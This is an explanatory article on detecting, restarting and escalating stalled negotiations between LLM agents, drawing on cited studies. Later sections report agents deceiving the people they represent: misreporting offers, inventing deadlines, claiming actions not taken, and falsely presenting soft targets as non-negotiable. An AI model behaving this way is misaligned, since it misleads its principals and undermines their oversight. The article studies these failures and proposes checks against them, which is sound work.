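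The largest version of DeepSeek-R1 in the tournament, with 70 billion parameters, found a partner on only one of 40 days in each role. Its replies took about 92 seconds on average because the model did not fit into the memory of the workstation's graphics card. In the logs of one series of talks, its first decision failed three times on each of three days. Eight of these nine attempts timed out, and the ninth ended in a server error. The model hadn't refused anything, so more flexible instructions would not have helped, even though the results alone could be mistaken for extreme stubbornness.

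A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 failed in a different way. Near the end of one negotiation, it tried three times to accept but included a price of $3,022.19 each time. An acceptance had to leave the price field empty, so the software ended the talks without a deal. A correctly formatted acceptance might not have been valid either, since two turns earlier the software had rejected an acceptance because no offer on the table met the agent's limit.

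Technical failures can look like good judgement. The tournament scored a day without a deal as zero, while one simple rule-based carrier lost an average of $60.90 a day. Four models did significantly better than this carrier, but two of them did so mostly by failing to trade. One found a partner on only 3% of days and the other on 38%.

An agent may also reach an agreement but end up without a partner. At the end of each day, the tournament's software matched shippers with carriers, and a shipper with several agreements got the cheapest carrier available. One trained carrier agent found a partner on 62% of days in a balanced market but on only 16% when shippers were scarce. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute this to the agent having trained without rivals, so it never learned that it could lose a shipper after agreeing on a price.

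The monitor should record explicit rejections separately from timeouts, invalid replies and deals lost to a rival. It should also track how often the first reply is valid. In the shipper role, this rate ranged from 26% to 98% across the nine models. The tournament's call logs saved the language model's moves but not the counterpart's offers, so they can't be used to reconstruct the gap between the two sides' offers.

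### Predicting a breakdown from the conversation

Researchers have also tried to predict failure from what the parties write. Yamaguchi and Fujita (2020), in *Breakdown Detection in Negotiation Dialogues (Student Abstract)*, trained several language classifiers on two collections of negotiations between people, one about the price of second-hand goods and the other about how to divide a set of items. About a quarter of the talks in each collection ended without agreement.

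Given the complete conversation, the classifier based on BERT, an early language model, detected 77% of the failures in the haggling talks and wrongly flagged 6% of the successes. In the other collection, it detected 62% of the failures and wrongly flagged 3% of the successes. When classifiers trained on shortened conversations were given more than half of the turns, over 70% of the failures they predicted were real. Classifiers trained on complete conversations raised more false alarms on partial ones, perhaps because they had learned to treat short conversations as failures.

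"More than half of the turns" is hard to apply while talks are running, because nobody knows in advance how long they will last. The halfway point of an eight-turn negotiation is turn four, but a developer watching at turn four cannot tell whether four or 14 turns remain. Developers should measure lead time as the number of rounds or minutes left before the deadline.

Earlier warnings are less accurate. In *I Beg to Differ* (2021), a model that predicted the outcomes of online disagreements scored 0.198 halfway through a conversation and 0.292 at the end. Even at the halfway point, it did better than systems that judged the complete conversation only by its sentiment or toxicity. *Exploring Early Prediction of Buyer-Seller Negotiation Outcomes* (2020) used the start of a conversation to predict the final price, which could help a monitor judge whether the talks are heading for a poor deal.

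A monitor is more useful if it gives a probability of failure than if it gives a yes or no. In *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024) had language models estimate the chances of various outcomes from unfinished conversations. They scored the estimates by the average squared difference between the probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. If a quarter of talks fail, always answering 25% gives an error of 0.1875. The large models, including GPT-4, improved on this kind of constant forecast by at most 9%, which in this example would reduce the error to about 0.171. Newer models may do better, but the small improvement suggests that the outcomes were still largely undecided when the models made their forecasts.

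Emotion is a stronger signal in disputes. Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, analysed 2,025 simulated disputes in which people argued over a refund for a basketball jersey. Overall, 19% ended without a resolution. The rate was 33% among the disputes with the most frustration and 6% among those with the least. In the failed disputes, sellers answered buyers' anger with their own, and the difference from successful talks appeared almost immediately after the first round.

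These are averages, and the participants reported their frustration only afterwards. Rakshit and colleagues used the emotions to predict how satisfied people were with the outcome, but did not test a way to detect breakdowns. Two language models may also deadlock while exchanging polite messages, so a monitor for automated talks should not depend on detecting anger.

A classifier trained on whether people agreed learns to predict all failures to agree, including those where refusing was correct. To detect missed deals, a developer needs training examples in which both parties' limits are known.

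### Fixed rules or a language model as judge

Fixed rules are predictable, take little computing power and suit anything that software can calculate, such as the gap between the sides, the time left or a breach of the limit. They work less well on text, where they can only catch failures that the developer has thought of. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) ended talks after eight turns, or after three consecutive rejections if the latest status also indicated stagnation or escalation. One version of its agent had four more rules for deadlock, which looked for a particular link, apologies or a build-up of technical terms, but only one of the four ever fired.

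A language model can recognise that "this is as far as we go" contradicts a new offer two messages later, even if the parties word it differently. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a small model monitored sellers for deception and warned the buyer. A manual check of 60 warnings found that 83% were justified, but it did not measure how much deception the monitor missed. With the warnings, buyers walked away more often and tended to pay less when they bought. Prices often still favoured the seller by a wide margin, so knowing about the deception did not make the buyer a good negotiator.

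That monitor read the seller's reasoning, which a real counterpart would be unlikely to share. The rise in walk-aways could also be good or bad, depending on how many of the abandoned deals were worth having. Model judges can approve faulty messages, so a judge's verdict should never cancel an alarm based on a calculation. It makes sense to let rules handle the numbers and use a model only for the text. The model should identify which messages seem contradictory so that software can check their figures.

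### Weighing false alarms against missed failures

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how often talks fail. *KODIS* (2025) reports that about 18% of its jersey disputes ended without agreement, compared with 3.5% in a collection of ordinary deal-making talks. If a monitor recognised 77% of failures and wrongly flagged 6% of successes in both settings, as the BERT classifier did in the haggling talks, about 74% of its alarms would be correct in the jersey disputes but only about 32% in the deal-making talks.

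| Per 1,000 talks | Failures | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 180 | 139 | 49 | 74% |
| Deal-making | 35 | 27 | 58 | 32% |

The same monitor is fairly reliable in disputes but wrong two times out of three in deal-making. Yamaguchi and Fujita argue that a detector should avoid false alarms even if it misses more failures. Whether this is right depends on what happens after an alarm.

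An alarm is worth acting on if p × h × L is greater than c, where p is the probability that the talks would miss a good deal, h is the chance that a response saves it, L is the value of the deal to the principal, and c is the cost of responding. Suppose a missed deal costs $5,000 and a response saves half of such deals. An automatic response that costs $200 in time and lost bargaining strength is worthwhile if p is above 8%. A response that takes $1,000 worth of an expert's time is worthwhile only if p is above 40%. An alarm that is right 32% of the time would therefore justify the first response but not the second, assuming every failure it correctly predicts is a missed good deal.

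If some of them are correct refusals, p is lower, and the response may do harm. A seller's agent that concedes more at every stall could sell the machine part for less than $80. The alarm should therefore include the best offer so far and the estimated chance that a deal is possible, and the agent should never loosen the principal's limit in response to an alarm.

Developers can choose the thresholds by replaying recorded talks in which they know both sides' limits. For each setting of the monitor, they can count how many missed deals it would have caught, how many rounds were left when it raised the alarm, and how many alarms it would have raised in talks that later succeeded. The replay should include negotiators who concede late, since they are easily mistaken for stalled ones, and talks in which no deal was possible, where the right response to an alarm may be to leave.

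## Restarting stalled talks without a person

When a monitor raises an alarm, software can try several remedies before it gives up or calls someone. Each remedy suits a different kind of stall, and some take far more resources than others.

| Remedy | Main cost | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the open points | One message | Misread offers and forgotten agreements |
| Offer several packages of equal value | A short calculation and some disclosure of priorities | Deadlock over one term, fixation on one deal |
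| Clear the agent's context | Loss of useful history | Repetition of the agent's own earlier moves |
| Model the counterpart afresh | Many more model calls | Wrong beliefs about what the counterpart will accept |
| Bring in a neutral mediator | A third party that both sides trust with private information | Hidden trades, anger, rival ideas of fairness |
| End with a recorded fallback | Possibly the deal itself | Talks in which no deal is possible or time has run out |

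None of these remedies may change the principal's limit, so every offer made after a restart has to pass the same code check as any other. Recent models still need that check. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), ten models bargained over a price with copies of themselves. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a deal worse than no deal in 8.9% of the talks where it had the least information about the other side.

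### Restating the open points

The agent sends one message that lists each side's latest binding offer, the terms they have settled and the terms still open, and asks the counterpart to correct any mistakes. Software should fill in the figures from the record of offers, because a model's description can be badly wrong. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues describe, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised GPT-5.1's share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they reached a more balanced deal. In another negotiation, GPT-5.1 claimed that no beneficial trade existed. Gemini disputed this, and the two then agreed on the trade with the largest possible total gain. These are selected conversations, so they don't show how often a correction works, but trying one takes almost no effort.

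Restating offers won't help if both sides understand them and still reject them. In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, Nakatsu and Wang call the result a polite loop, in which an agent keeps repeating the same approach in new, fluent wording and the counterpart keeps rejecting it. Their sales agents did this in all five runs where they used only ordinary sales tactics, and none of their 20 messages met the counterpart's conditions.

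### Offering packages of equal value

Suppose a firm wants to buy a machine with delivery in two weeks. Its agent bids $9,600, the seller's agent asks for $9,900, and neither changes its price. A later delivery would be worth less to the buyer but would spare the seller overtime. Each agent has access only to its own side's limits.

| Delivery | Buyer's highest price | Seller's lowest price | Buyer's package | Seller's gain from the package |
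|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $10,000 | $9,700 | $9,600 | −$100 |
| 4 weeks | $9,800 | $9,100 | $9,400 | $300 |
| 6 weeks | $9,400 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $0 |

The buyer's bid of $9,600 would give it a surplus of $400, so the agent subtracts $400 from its highest price for each delivery date and offers all three packages at once. The buyer does equally well under any of them, but the seller should choose four weeks at $9,400, which gives it the largest surplus, $300. The buyer has conceded nothing from its earlier bid, and the total surplus is $700, compared with $300 for any deal with delivery in two weeks.

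If the seller rejects all three packages, the buyer's agent can lower its target surplus to $300 and raise each price by $100. This is a real concession, and the seller can take it on whichever date suits it best. The message must state that accepting one package withdraws the others, or the buyer might end up with three machines. Calculating the packages in code also makes sense, because the agents in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations often gave up valuable terms for nothing in return.

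From the packages, a seller can tell that the buyer would wait two more weeks for $200 off, and another two for a further $400, but not what the buyer's limit is. Revealing preferences in this way can help or hurt. Erdogan and colleagues also had pairs of agents trade goods, telling each agent either how the other ranked the goods or exactly how much the other valued them. With two goods, exact values lowered the total gains of GPT-5.1 pairs from 97.2% to 88.4% of the maximum. Several models used the extra detail to make counteroffers that raised their own gain but reduced the other side's by more. With ten goods, exact values raised the total gains of GPT-5.1 pairs from 63.8% to 80.4%, because good trades were harder to find without them.

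Both agents in that experiment learned each other's values, while here only the buyer reveals anything. Still, the results suggest that exact packages are most useful in contracts with many terms. When the parties are negotiating only a price and a date, it may be enough for the buyer's agent to mention that it would accept a later delivery in exchange for a lower price. If price is the only term, packages can't help.

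### Clearing the agent's context

An agent's record of the talks can keep it repeating a poor plan, as Yao and colleagues showed in resource games. Deleting the record takes no computing power, but the agent loses whatever it had learned.

Nakatsu and Wang tested a drastic version of this remedy on their own sales system. A team of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents offered a research service to a simulated fund executive. By the third message, the executive demanded that the agents follow a link to a confidentiality agreement and refused to move on until they did. The agents' rules forbade them to follow it.

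The recovery procedure does not need a language model. A detector fires when the executive's reply contains the link and the agents' last message did not repeat it. The software then deletes the agents' record of the conversation, typically about 4,800 characters, leaving a single starting sentence, and sends a fixed message of 394 characters. The detector recognised the deadlock in all 15 runs. The executive agreed to a meeting in all five runs that used the deletion and the fixed message, and in none of the five runs without them.

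There is no good reason to expect similar success in an open negotiation, where a seller who needs $80 for a machine part won't sell it for $71.40, whatever words the buyer uses. The executive's decision instead depended on fixed text patterns, such as a question mark, an offer at the list price with payment in advance, and certain phrases about overworked analysts. Nakatsu and Wang state that they wrote both these patterns and the message that satisfied them, so the message was bound to work every time, and five successes are no more informative than one.

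The comparison was also uneven, because the runs without recovery ended as soon as the detector fired, so the agents never got another attempt. Deleting the record can only matter if the agent then has to write or decide something itself. Here the wording of the next message was fixed, the executive kept its own memory, and the run ended with its reply, so the deletion can't have contributed to the successes.

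In a third set of five runs, a model wrote the recovery message after the deletion. All five messages failed a check in code for the required phrases, although another model acting as a judge had approved four of them. The software sent the fixed message instead, and all five runs ended with a meeting. The instructions for the writing model had left out one of the required phrases, so its failure is not surprising. Some of its messages might have worked, since the check was stricter than the executive's own rule, but nobody saved the texts to confirm this. Still, if a restart message must contain something definite, such as the current offer and its expiry date, checking for it in code is safer than asking a second model.

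In a real negotiation, a restarted agent shouldn't forget everything. If the buyer of the machine part has bid $71.40 and its agent restarts without any record, the agent might well open at $60, and the seller, who remembers the higher bid, would see this as bad faith. The software should therefore put the mandate, the binding offers and the settled terms in the new context, and leave out only the conversation around them.

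### Modelling the counterpart afresh

If an agent is stuck because it misjudges the counterpart, it needs to understand better what the other side wants. A fairly easy way to help is to make the agent write down its assumptions and a plan before each message. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues added two such steps. In one, the agent tracks the counterpart's likely preferences and view of the talks, and in the other it sets goals and tactics for the round. They tested this planning scaffold on a job offer with six terms, which each model negotiated 20 times with a copy of itself.

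The scaffold significantly raised the joint surplus of six of the 13 models, most of them weaker ones. It made no detectable difference for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4, which already reached at least 94% of the largest possible surplus and so had little left to gain. The scaffold did help Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model at the time.

However, these results cover only talks that ended in a confirmed deal, and some models closed fewer deals with the scaffold. Counting the other talks as zero changes the results.

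| Model | Surplus in closed deals, without and with scaffold | Deals out of 20, without and with | Surplus over all 20 talks, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75%, 86% | 20, 12 | 75%, 52% |
| Grok 3 | 85%, 96% | 19, 15 | 81%, 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80%, 90% | 19, 20 | 76%, 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95%, 95% | 20, 18 | 95%, 85% |
| GPT-5 | 96%, 97% | 19, 19 | 91%, 92% |

With only 20 talks per model, a difference of one or two deals could be chance, but Gemini 2.5 Flash reached eight fewer with the scaffold. The deals it did reach were better, but it lost so many that it did worse overall. Planning of this kind seems to suit agents that settle too early on a mediocre contract. There is less reason to expect it to prevent talks from failing when they are close to doing so. It can also make a model's arithmetic less accurate. In negotiations with several terms, the share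 of correct calculations by Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 80.0% to 56.8%.

An agent can also rehearse the rest of the talks before sending a message, though this takes more computation. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents play the same negotiation game repeatedly, with their own agent rehearsing before each move. In one game, the seller's cost was 43 and the buyer's budget was 63.

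1. A second language model reads the earlier negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves, and takes on the opponent's role.
2. The agent thinks of several different strategies, normally five, and drafts a message for each.
3. For each draft, the agent and the simulated opponent play the negotiation through to the end.
4. The agent sends the draft that led to the highest reward.

Liu and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, each in four combinations of game and role. The method raised the average reward in all 12 cases and did better than every alternative they tested in 11 of them. Letting the model think for longer lowered the reward in four of the eight cases where they tried it. But with Gemini, comparing four drafts used about 11 times as much text as the plain model, and comparing ten used about 29 times as much for hardly any further gain.

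Liu and colleagues prove that, in their games, no single way of negotiating works best against everyone, so finding one is not a way to avoid this effort. A fixed policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible move. An agent sends a free-text message with its offer, and any fixed policy has some message that it is least likely to send. If there are 1,000 possible messages, it sends this one at most 0.1% of the time. Suppose an opponent accepts any offer that doesn't hurt it if the offer comes with exactly this message, and otherwise ends the talks. Against this opponent, the fixed policy earns on average at most 0.02 out of a possible 20. A policy made for this opponent would send the right message with the most demanding acceptable offer and earn all 20.

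The proof is valid, but it relies on an opponent who waits for a password. Few counterparts do this, although the simulated executive in Nakatsu and Wang's test comes close. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much an agent gains by adapting to ordinary counterparts. A more relevant experiment, in the paper that contains the theorem, compared seven negotiation styles, including cunning, desperate, fair and fully rational ones. None was consistently the best. Even when the models had a record of earlier games, their rewards mostly stagnated over 20 games.

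Liu and colleagues studied repeated games rather than stalled talks. In a first meeting, the simulated opponent can be based only on the current conversation. They also instruct it to assume the best outcome for the agent whenever it is unsure. This encourages exploration when there will be another game, but in a single negotiation it could make holding out look better than it is. A developer who uses the method to restart talks should probably remove that instruction.

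Errors in the simulation also add up. If the predicted probabilities of the counterpart's replies are off by at most 5 percentage points at each turn, the estimated value of a policy can be wrong by up to 5% of the maximum reward when one reply remains, and by up to 20% when four remain.

Better predictions also help only an agent that uses them, which GPT-4o-mini hardly did in TERMS-Bench.

### Bringing in a neutral mediator

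A mediator can find trades that neither side sees, because both can tell it things they would not tell each other. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes automated mediators that ask each side a series of questions and search for better deals as the answers come in, without needing each side's complete preferences at the start.

In the machine sale, a mediator could ask the buyer how much a delay from two weeks to four would cost it, and the seller how much the delay would save. The answers are $200 and $600. The mediator can then propose the later date with $400 off the price they would otherwise have agreed on, which leaves each side $200 better off. Either side could still lie to get a better price, so the theorem of Myerson and Satterthwaite still applies when there is a mediator.

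Erdogan and colleagues tested a mediator that tried to maximise the total gain, and either agent could refuse its proposal. The results were nearly optimal when the mediator knew both sides' exact values. In the same markets, agents that negotiated directly did better when they knew only how the other side ranked its priorities. Giving exact figures to the mediator but not to the counterpart therefore seems wise.

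Mediation does not help every group. In *ProMediate*, Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) simulated multi-party talks in six cases from Harvard negotiation courses. They compared talks without a mediator, with a generic mediator, and with one that looked for misunderstandings, anger, poor reasoning and communication failures. A language model scored how much the parties' agreement grew from the start of the talks to the end, in percentage points.

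| Parties' style | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially aware mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding conflict | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

Compared with having no mediator, the socially aware mediator helped most when the parties competed. When the parties avoided conflict, both mediators made things worse, perhaps because they interrupted parties who were dealing with the easy topics first. The score measures how close the parties' expressed views were, not whether they signed a good contract. GPT-4.1 acted as both mediator and judge, and the interventions it rated highly were no more likely than others to be followed by growing agreement.

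*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) provides the best evidence with real people. Its language model mediated alone, whereas early systems such as LLMediator (2023) only assisted a human mediator. In the dispute over a basketball jersey, 164 people played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. Some had a mediator based on GPT-5, some had an inexperienced human mediator, and some had no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see what mattered most to each side.

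| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Inexperienced person | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences are not statistically significant. With so few disputes, the AI mediator could plausibly have changed the failure rate by anything from a 25-percentage-point decrease to an 11-point increase, compared with no mediator. Newer models might do better, but so far this is weak evidence for using a mediator to prevent a breakdown.

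The AI mediator did calm the sellers down. Negative emotion in their messages, as rated by a language model, fell by about a quarter after the AI mediator spoke, while the human mediators had no significant effect. The AI mediator also suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. One of its messages offered two packages "to break the deadlock": an apology, a corrected review and store credit, or a full refund for the returned jersey with neutral reviews. Deals seemed better with the AI mediator than with the human ones when the two sides had different priorities, and so more to gain from trading, but this result narrowly missed significance. The human mediators were untrained, so Hale and Gratch can't show how the AI mediator compares with a professional.

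A mediator can also make people more stubborn by agreeing with them too much. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), students prepared for a dispute with their roommates by talking to either an AI system or a professional mediator. The AI affirmed what the students said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the professionals. Afterwards, students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (by 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who had talked to a professional rated them as less important (by 0.36). Changing the AI's instructions reduced the share of affirming messages to 16.8%. It is still unclear whether this also made students more flexible, and none of them went on to negotiate.

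The main reason to add a mediator between two software agents is that it can compare their private values, and a short program may do this as well as a language model. Calming the agents is unlikely to matter much.

### Ending with a recorded fallback

The agent should plan in advance how to end the talks if the remedies fail. In the last round, it should accept the best binding offer if that is better than no deal, and otherwise leave.

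The software should record the final offers, the remedies it tried and the reason for stopping, so that talks can restart if circumstances change. For example, if the seller of the machine part later needs only $65 instead of $80, its agent can go back to the buyer who bid $71.40.

A final offer needs checking too. Erdogan and colleagues ran price negotiations limited to six messages. The sixth could only be an acceptance or a rejection, so the fifth was the last chance to make an offer. When both sides knew each other's limits, GPT-5.1 used the fifth message to make an offer in 56.7% of its talks. In 76.5% of these offers, it demanded a larger share than it had in its previous offer. A simple rule in the code can prevent an agent from making a final offer that is worse for the counterpart than its previous one.

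The parties can also agree in advance on a default that applies if talks stall, such as an equal split or a decision by a third party. But the default affects how they bargain before it applies. In *Sharing the Road*, the default favoured the automated vehicles, so their agent had little reason to settle for less.

Some talks should skip the restart and go straight to this step. Zhu and colleagues include a case in which a developer wants to buy a historic house and secretly plans to use the site commercially. The owners will sell only if the house stays residential permanently and the buyer reveals its plans. Weaker agents often kept haggling over the price or tried to hide the buyer's intentions. No price, package or mediator can make these demands compatible, and a restart would only give the agent more chances to sign something its principal must refuse.

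## Calling a person into the negotiation

Some stalls need a decision the software has no authority to make. If the seller of the machine part now has a full warehouse and would take $75 instead of $80, only the seller can change the limit. Escalation means handing such a decision to a person while the negotiation is running. It can keep a good deal from being lost, but it takes the person's time, and the counterpart may leave before the answer comes. The developer therefore has to decide in advance when the agent should call someone and what that person will see.

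### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the person decides | Can it save a stalled deal? | Can it stop a bad deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start only | The mandate | Only if the mandate foresaw the problem | Only through the limits in the mandate |
| Approval of the final deal | Yes or no to the agreed terms | No | Yes |
| Calls on an alarm | How to continue | Yes | Only if something triggers an alarm |
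| Full takeover | Every further move | Yes | Yes, if the person keeps to the limit |

Project Deal, the marketplace for Anthropic's employees, used the first arrangement. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, their target prices and their preferred negotiating style. PYMNTS adds that sellers also gave the lowest prices they would accept. Anthropic's team turned the answers into instructions for each agent. The agents then posted more than 500 listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. The employees only had to exchange the goods.

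The employees were broadly satisfied, and some would have paid for such a service. The average deal was worth about $22, so a single sale would rarely have justified interrupting someone. A firm negotiating a yearly supply contract has far more at stake and may need a different arrangement. Project Deal doesn't show how many lost deals a person could have saved, because the agents never called anyone. The gap between 500 listings and 186 deals doesn't measure this, since many items may have found no buyer.

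Having a person approve the final deal protects the principal from a bad one, but it doesn't help when talks stall, because there is no deal to approve. Calling a person when an alarm goes off is the only arrangement that targets stalled talks and still leaves the routine work to the agent. A full takeover makes sense when the rest of the negotiation depends on things the agent can't judge, such as a long relationship between two firms.

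A firm can combine these arrangements. It might let the agent close small orders alone, require approval for orders above $10,000, and have the monitor call a human buyer whenever talks stall.

### When a call is worth its cost

For a call to a person, the rule for acting on an alarm becomes

p(q₁ − q₀)V > c

The symbol p now stands for the chance that a deal is feasible. If it is, q₁ is the chance of closing it with the person's help, and q₀ is the chance of closing it without that help. V is the principal's surplus from the deal, and c is the cost of the person's attention and the delay. The rule compares the average earnings of an agent that carries on alone, pq₀V, with those of an agent that calls the person, pq₁V − c.

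Suppose, using made-up numbers, that p is 0.6, q₁ − q₀ is 0.5 and c is $30. If the deal is worth $400 to the principal, a call adds $120 on average, so the agent should make it. If the deal is worth $60, a call adds only $18, so the agent should carry on alone. The average gain from a call equals its $30 cost when the deal is worth $100.

In the stalled talks over the machine part, the seller's monitor estimated a 32% chance that a deal was possible. The seller's surplus would be $5 per part if the parties settled halfway between their limits. With q₁ − q₀ still at 0.5, a call adds about $0.80 for a single part and about $80 for an order of 100, so it is justified for the large order but not for the single part. The buyer's agent has less reason to call in either case, because it can still accept the seller's standing price of $88.70, which puts its q₀ close to 1.

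A slow reply raises c and also lowers q₁. In the $400 example, suppose q₁ is 0.7 and q₀ is 0.2, but the counterpart has a 20% chance of leaving before the person answers. Then q₁ falls to 0.56, and the call adds about $86 instead of $120.

The hardest number to estimate is q₁ − q₀. It is large if the person can do something the agent can't, such as add a term outside the agent's authority, supply a missing fact or phone someone they know at the other firm. It is close to zero if the person would only repeat the agent's arguments, and then even a very valuable deal may not justify calling them in.

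The person may also change the limit, but only if the principal's situation has changed. A buyer whose other supplier has just gone out of business can reasonably pay more than before, but raising the limit merely because the seller won't move turns a correct refusal into a bad deal. The rule above omits this risk. To include it, the developer can subtract (1 − p)bL from the left-hand side, where b is the chance that the person signs a deal when no deal is feasible, and L is the resulting loss. For the order of 100 parts, with b at 10% and L at $500, this lowers the benefit of a call from about $80 to about $45.

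A regular counterpart may notice that every deadlock brings in a person who then concedes. It would have good reason to cause more deadlocks, which would hurt the agent's side in later negotiations. The person should therefore be as ready to hold firm or leave as to concede, and the agent need not tell the counterpart why it is pausing.

A firm can measure the benefit of calling a person by randomizing some of the calls. When an alarm is near the threshold, the software chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to call a person or let the agent continue. The firm should then compare the average surplus between the two groups, not the deal rate.

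### How an agent behaves when its user is there

The largest experiment on this subject used simulated people. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared 11,200 negotiations with and without a user, their word for the principal. Their test framework, PRESENT, covers seven games and eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Each model played each game against a copy of itself, 100 times with a user on one side and 100 times without.

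An agent without a user had the principal's preferences in its instructions, while an agent with a user had to ask the user for them. GPT-5.6 Terra played the user, who gave advice before the first offer, answered questions during the talks and had to approve the final deal, but could not read the messages between the agents.

The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average, although the effect varied greatly between games.

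| What the parties negotiated | Change in payout with a user |
|---|---|
| Price of an unspecified good | +35.8% |
| Division of $100 | +25.9% |
| Hourly rate of an engineer | +19.2% |
| Price of a bicycle | +12.4% |
| Price of a used car | +1.4% |
| Division of camping supplies | +1.0%, not significant |
| Division of books, hats and balls | −0.7%, not significant |

In the first five games, better terms for one side mean worse terms for the other. In the last two, the parties value the items differently and can both gain from a good trade. The user made no detectable difference in those two games. A user's advice seems to have helped agents win a larger share without helping them find better trades. The figure for the car is hard to compare with the others because the score counts the seller's whole price as a gain, even though the seller's minimum is $12,000. On that scale, an extra $200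 is less than 2%.

Pan and colleagues do not report how many talks failed. Failed talks enter only the average payout, where each counts as 5 points in the camping supplies game and zero in the other games. An agent can earn a higher average payout while failing more often. Suppose two parties can share a surplus of $50. An agent that always agrees on an even split earns $25 on average. An agent that demands more, earns $34 per deal and fails in a fifth of its talks averages $27.20, which is 9% higher. PRESENT therefore provides no estimate of q₁ − q₀. In every game, some deal was also better than none for both sides, so the experiment did not test whether a user helps an agent walk away when it should.

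Two variations give more evidence about where the gain came from. In one, the user advised the agent before the talks and then answered every question with "I'll leave it to you". In the other, the user gave the agent the private information but no advice, and later approved everything.

| User's part | Change in payout | Runs with false or pressuring messages to the user | Runs with misbehaviour towards the counterpart |
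|---|---|---|---|
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |
| Opening advice only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| No user | | | 2.6% |

About half of the gain came from the opening consultation, and a passive user added nothing. In a further test on four of the models and a selection of games, the opening consultation accounted for 18.6 of the 24.0 percentage points gained. Careful instructions at the start therefore seem to provide much of the benefit of a user who stays involved.

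A real person might not provide the same benefit. The simulated user was a capable language model, so the agent was in effect getting bargaining advice from a second model. The gain also depended on which model played the user. In the division of $100, tested with three of the agent models, the average gain was 24.9% with GPT-5.6 Terra as the user and 10.8% with Claude Sonnet 5.

### Harder bargaining and hardened preferences

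Agents with a user bargained more aggressively than agents without one. On average, their opening offers were 0.30 standard deviations more extreme and their concessions were 0.37 standard deviations smaller. They made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9. Within most models, more extreme opening offers correlated with higher payouts (median correlation 0.39). The correlation was weaker for smaller concessions (0.18).

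More worryingly, agents presented soft preferences to the counterpart as fixed in 17.4% of runs with a user, compared with 2.9% of runs without one. In one case, the user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent not to invent a stricter limit. The agent then told the counterpart that the figure was "non-negotiable".

This user had labelled the preference clearly, but that did not help. Agents also gained almost nothing from the tactic, which had a correlation of only 0.08 with their payouts. It could do harm, because a counterpart that believes the claim may leave even though the principal would have accepted less. Software can catch some of these cases by searching outgoing messages for words such as "final" or "non-negotiable" and comparing the figure next to them with the limits in the mandate.

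### False reports to the user

In 14.3% of the runs with an active user, the agent misled or pressured the person it represented. Most often it misreported the offers or left out an important alternative (13.0% of runs). In 3.3% of runs it claimed to have done something it had not done, and in 2.5% it invented a reason to hurry. One agent announced that it would finalise a deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although no such limit existed.

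The rates varied widely by model, from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the messages, and it agreed fairly well with one researcher's labels on 20 negotiations, with an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. The misbehaviour did not raise the agents' payouts, so a developer who looks only at results would not notice it.

False reports can also prevent a deal. In one negotiation over books, hats and balls, the counterpart offered the user both hats, worth 6 points. The agent reported that the user would also get the ball, which would have made the offer worth 7. The user agreed, but then saw the real terms attached to the approval request and refused them. The agent blamed the system for the difference. Partly because of the false report, the user had turned down 6 points when a failed negotiation would score nothing.

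In another run, with users on both sides, an agent proposed a division of camping supplies and the counterpart accepted it. The agent then told its user that the deal's 16 points fell short of an "acceptable minimum" of 19, and it leaned towards refusing. The user refused, although 19 was only a target and ending without a deal would have left the user with 5 points.

The approval step gave agents many of their opportunities for such reports. When Pan and colleagues removed it in the smaller test, the share of runs with false or pressuring messages to the user fell from 13.4% to 4.3%. The payout gain hardly changed, at 22.5% compared with 24.0%. Approval can still be useful, because its main purpose is to stop rare, costly mistakes, which have little effect on an average. But the person should approve the actual terms rather than the agent's account of them.

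### What the person must receive

The software should prepare the handover from its own records. Here is what the seller of 100 machine parts might see after round six.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Standing offers | The buyer bids $71.40 per part. The seller asks $88.70. |
| Own limit | $80 per part |
| Concessions so far | The buyer has come up by $11.40, from $60.00. The seller has come down by $11.30, from $100.00. |
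| Reason for the alarm | The gap shrank by only 3% and 1% in the last two rounds. |
| Chance that a deal is possible | 32%, based on earlier buyers |
| Time left | Four rounds |
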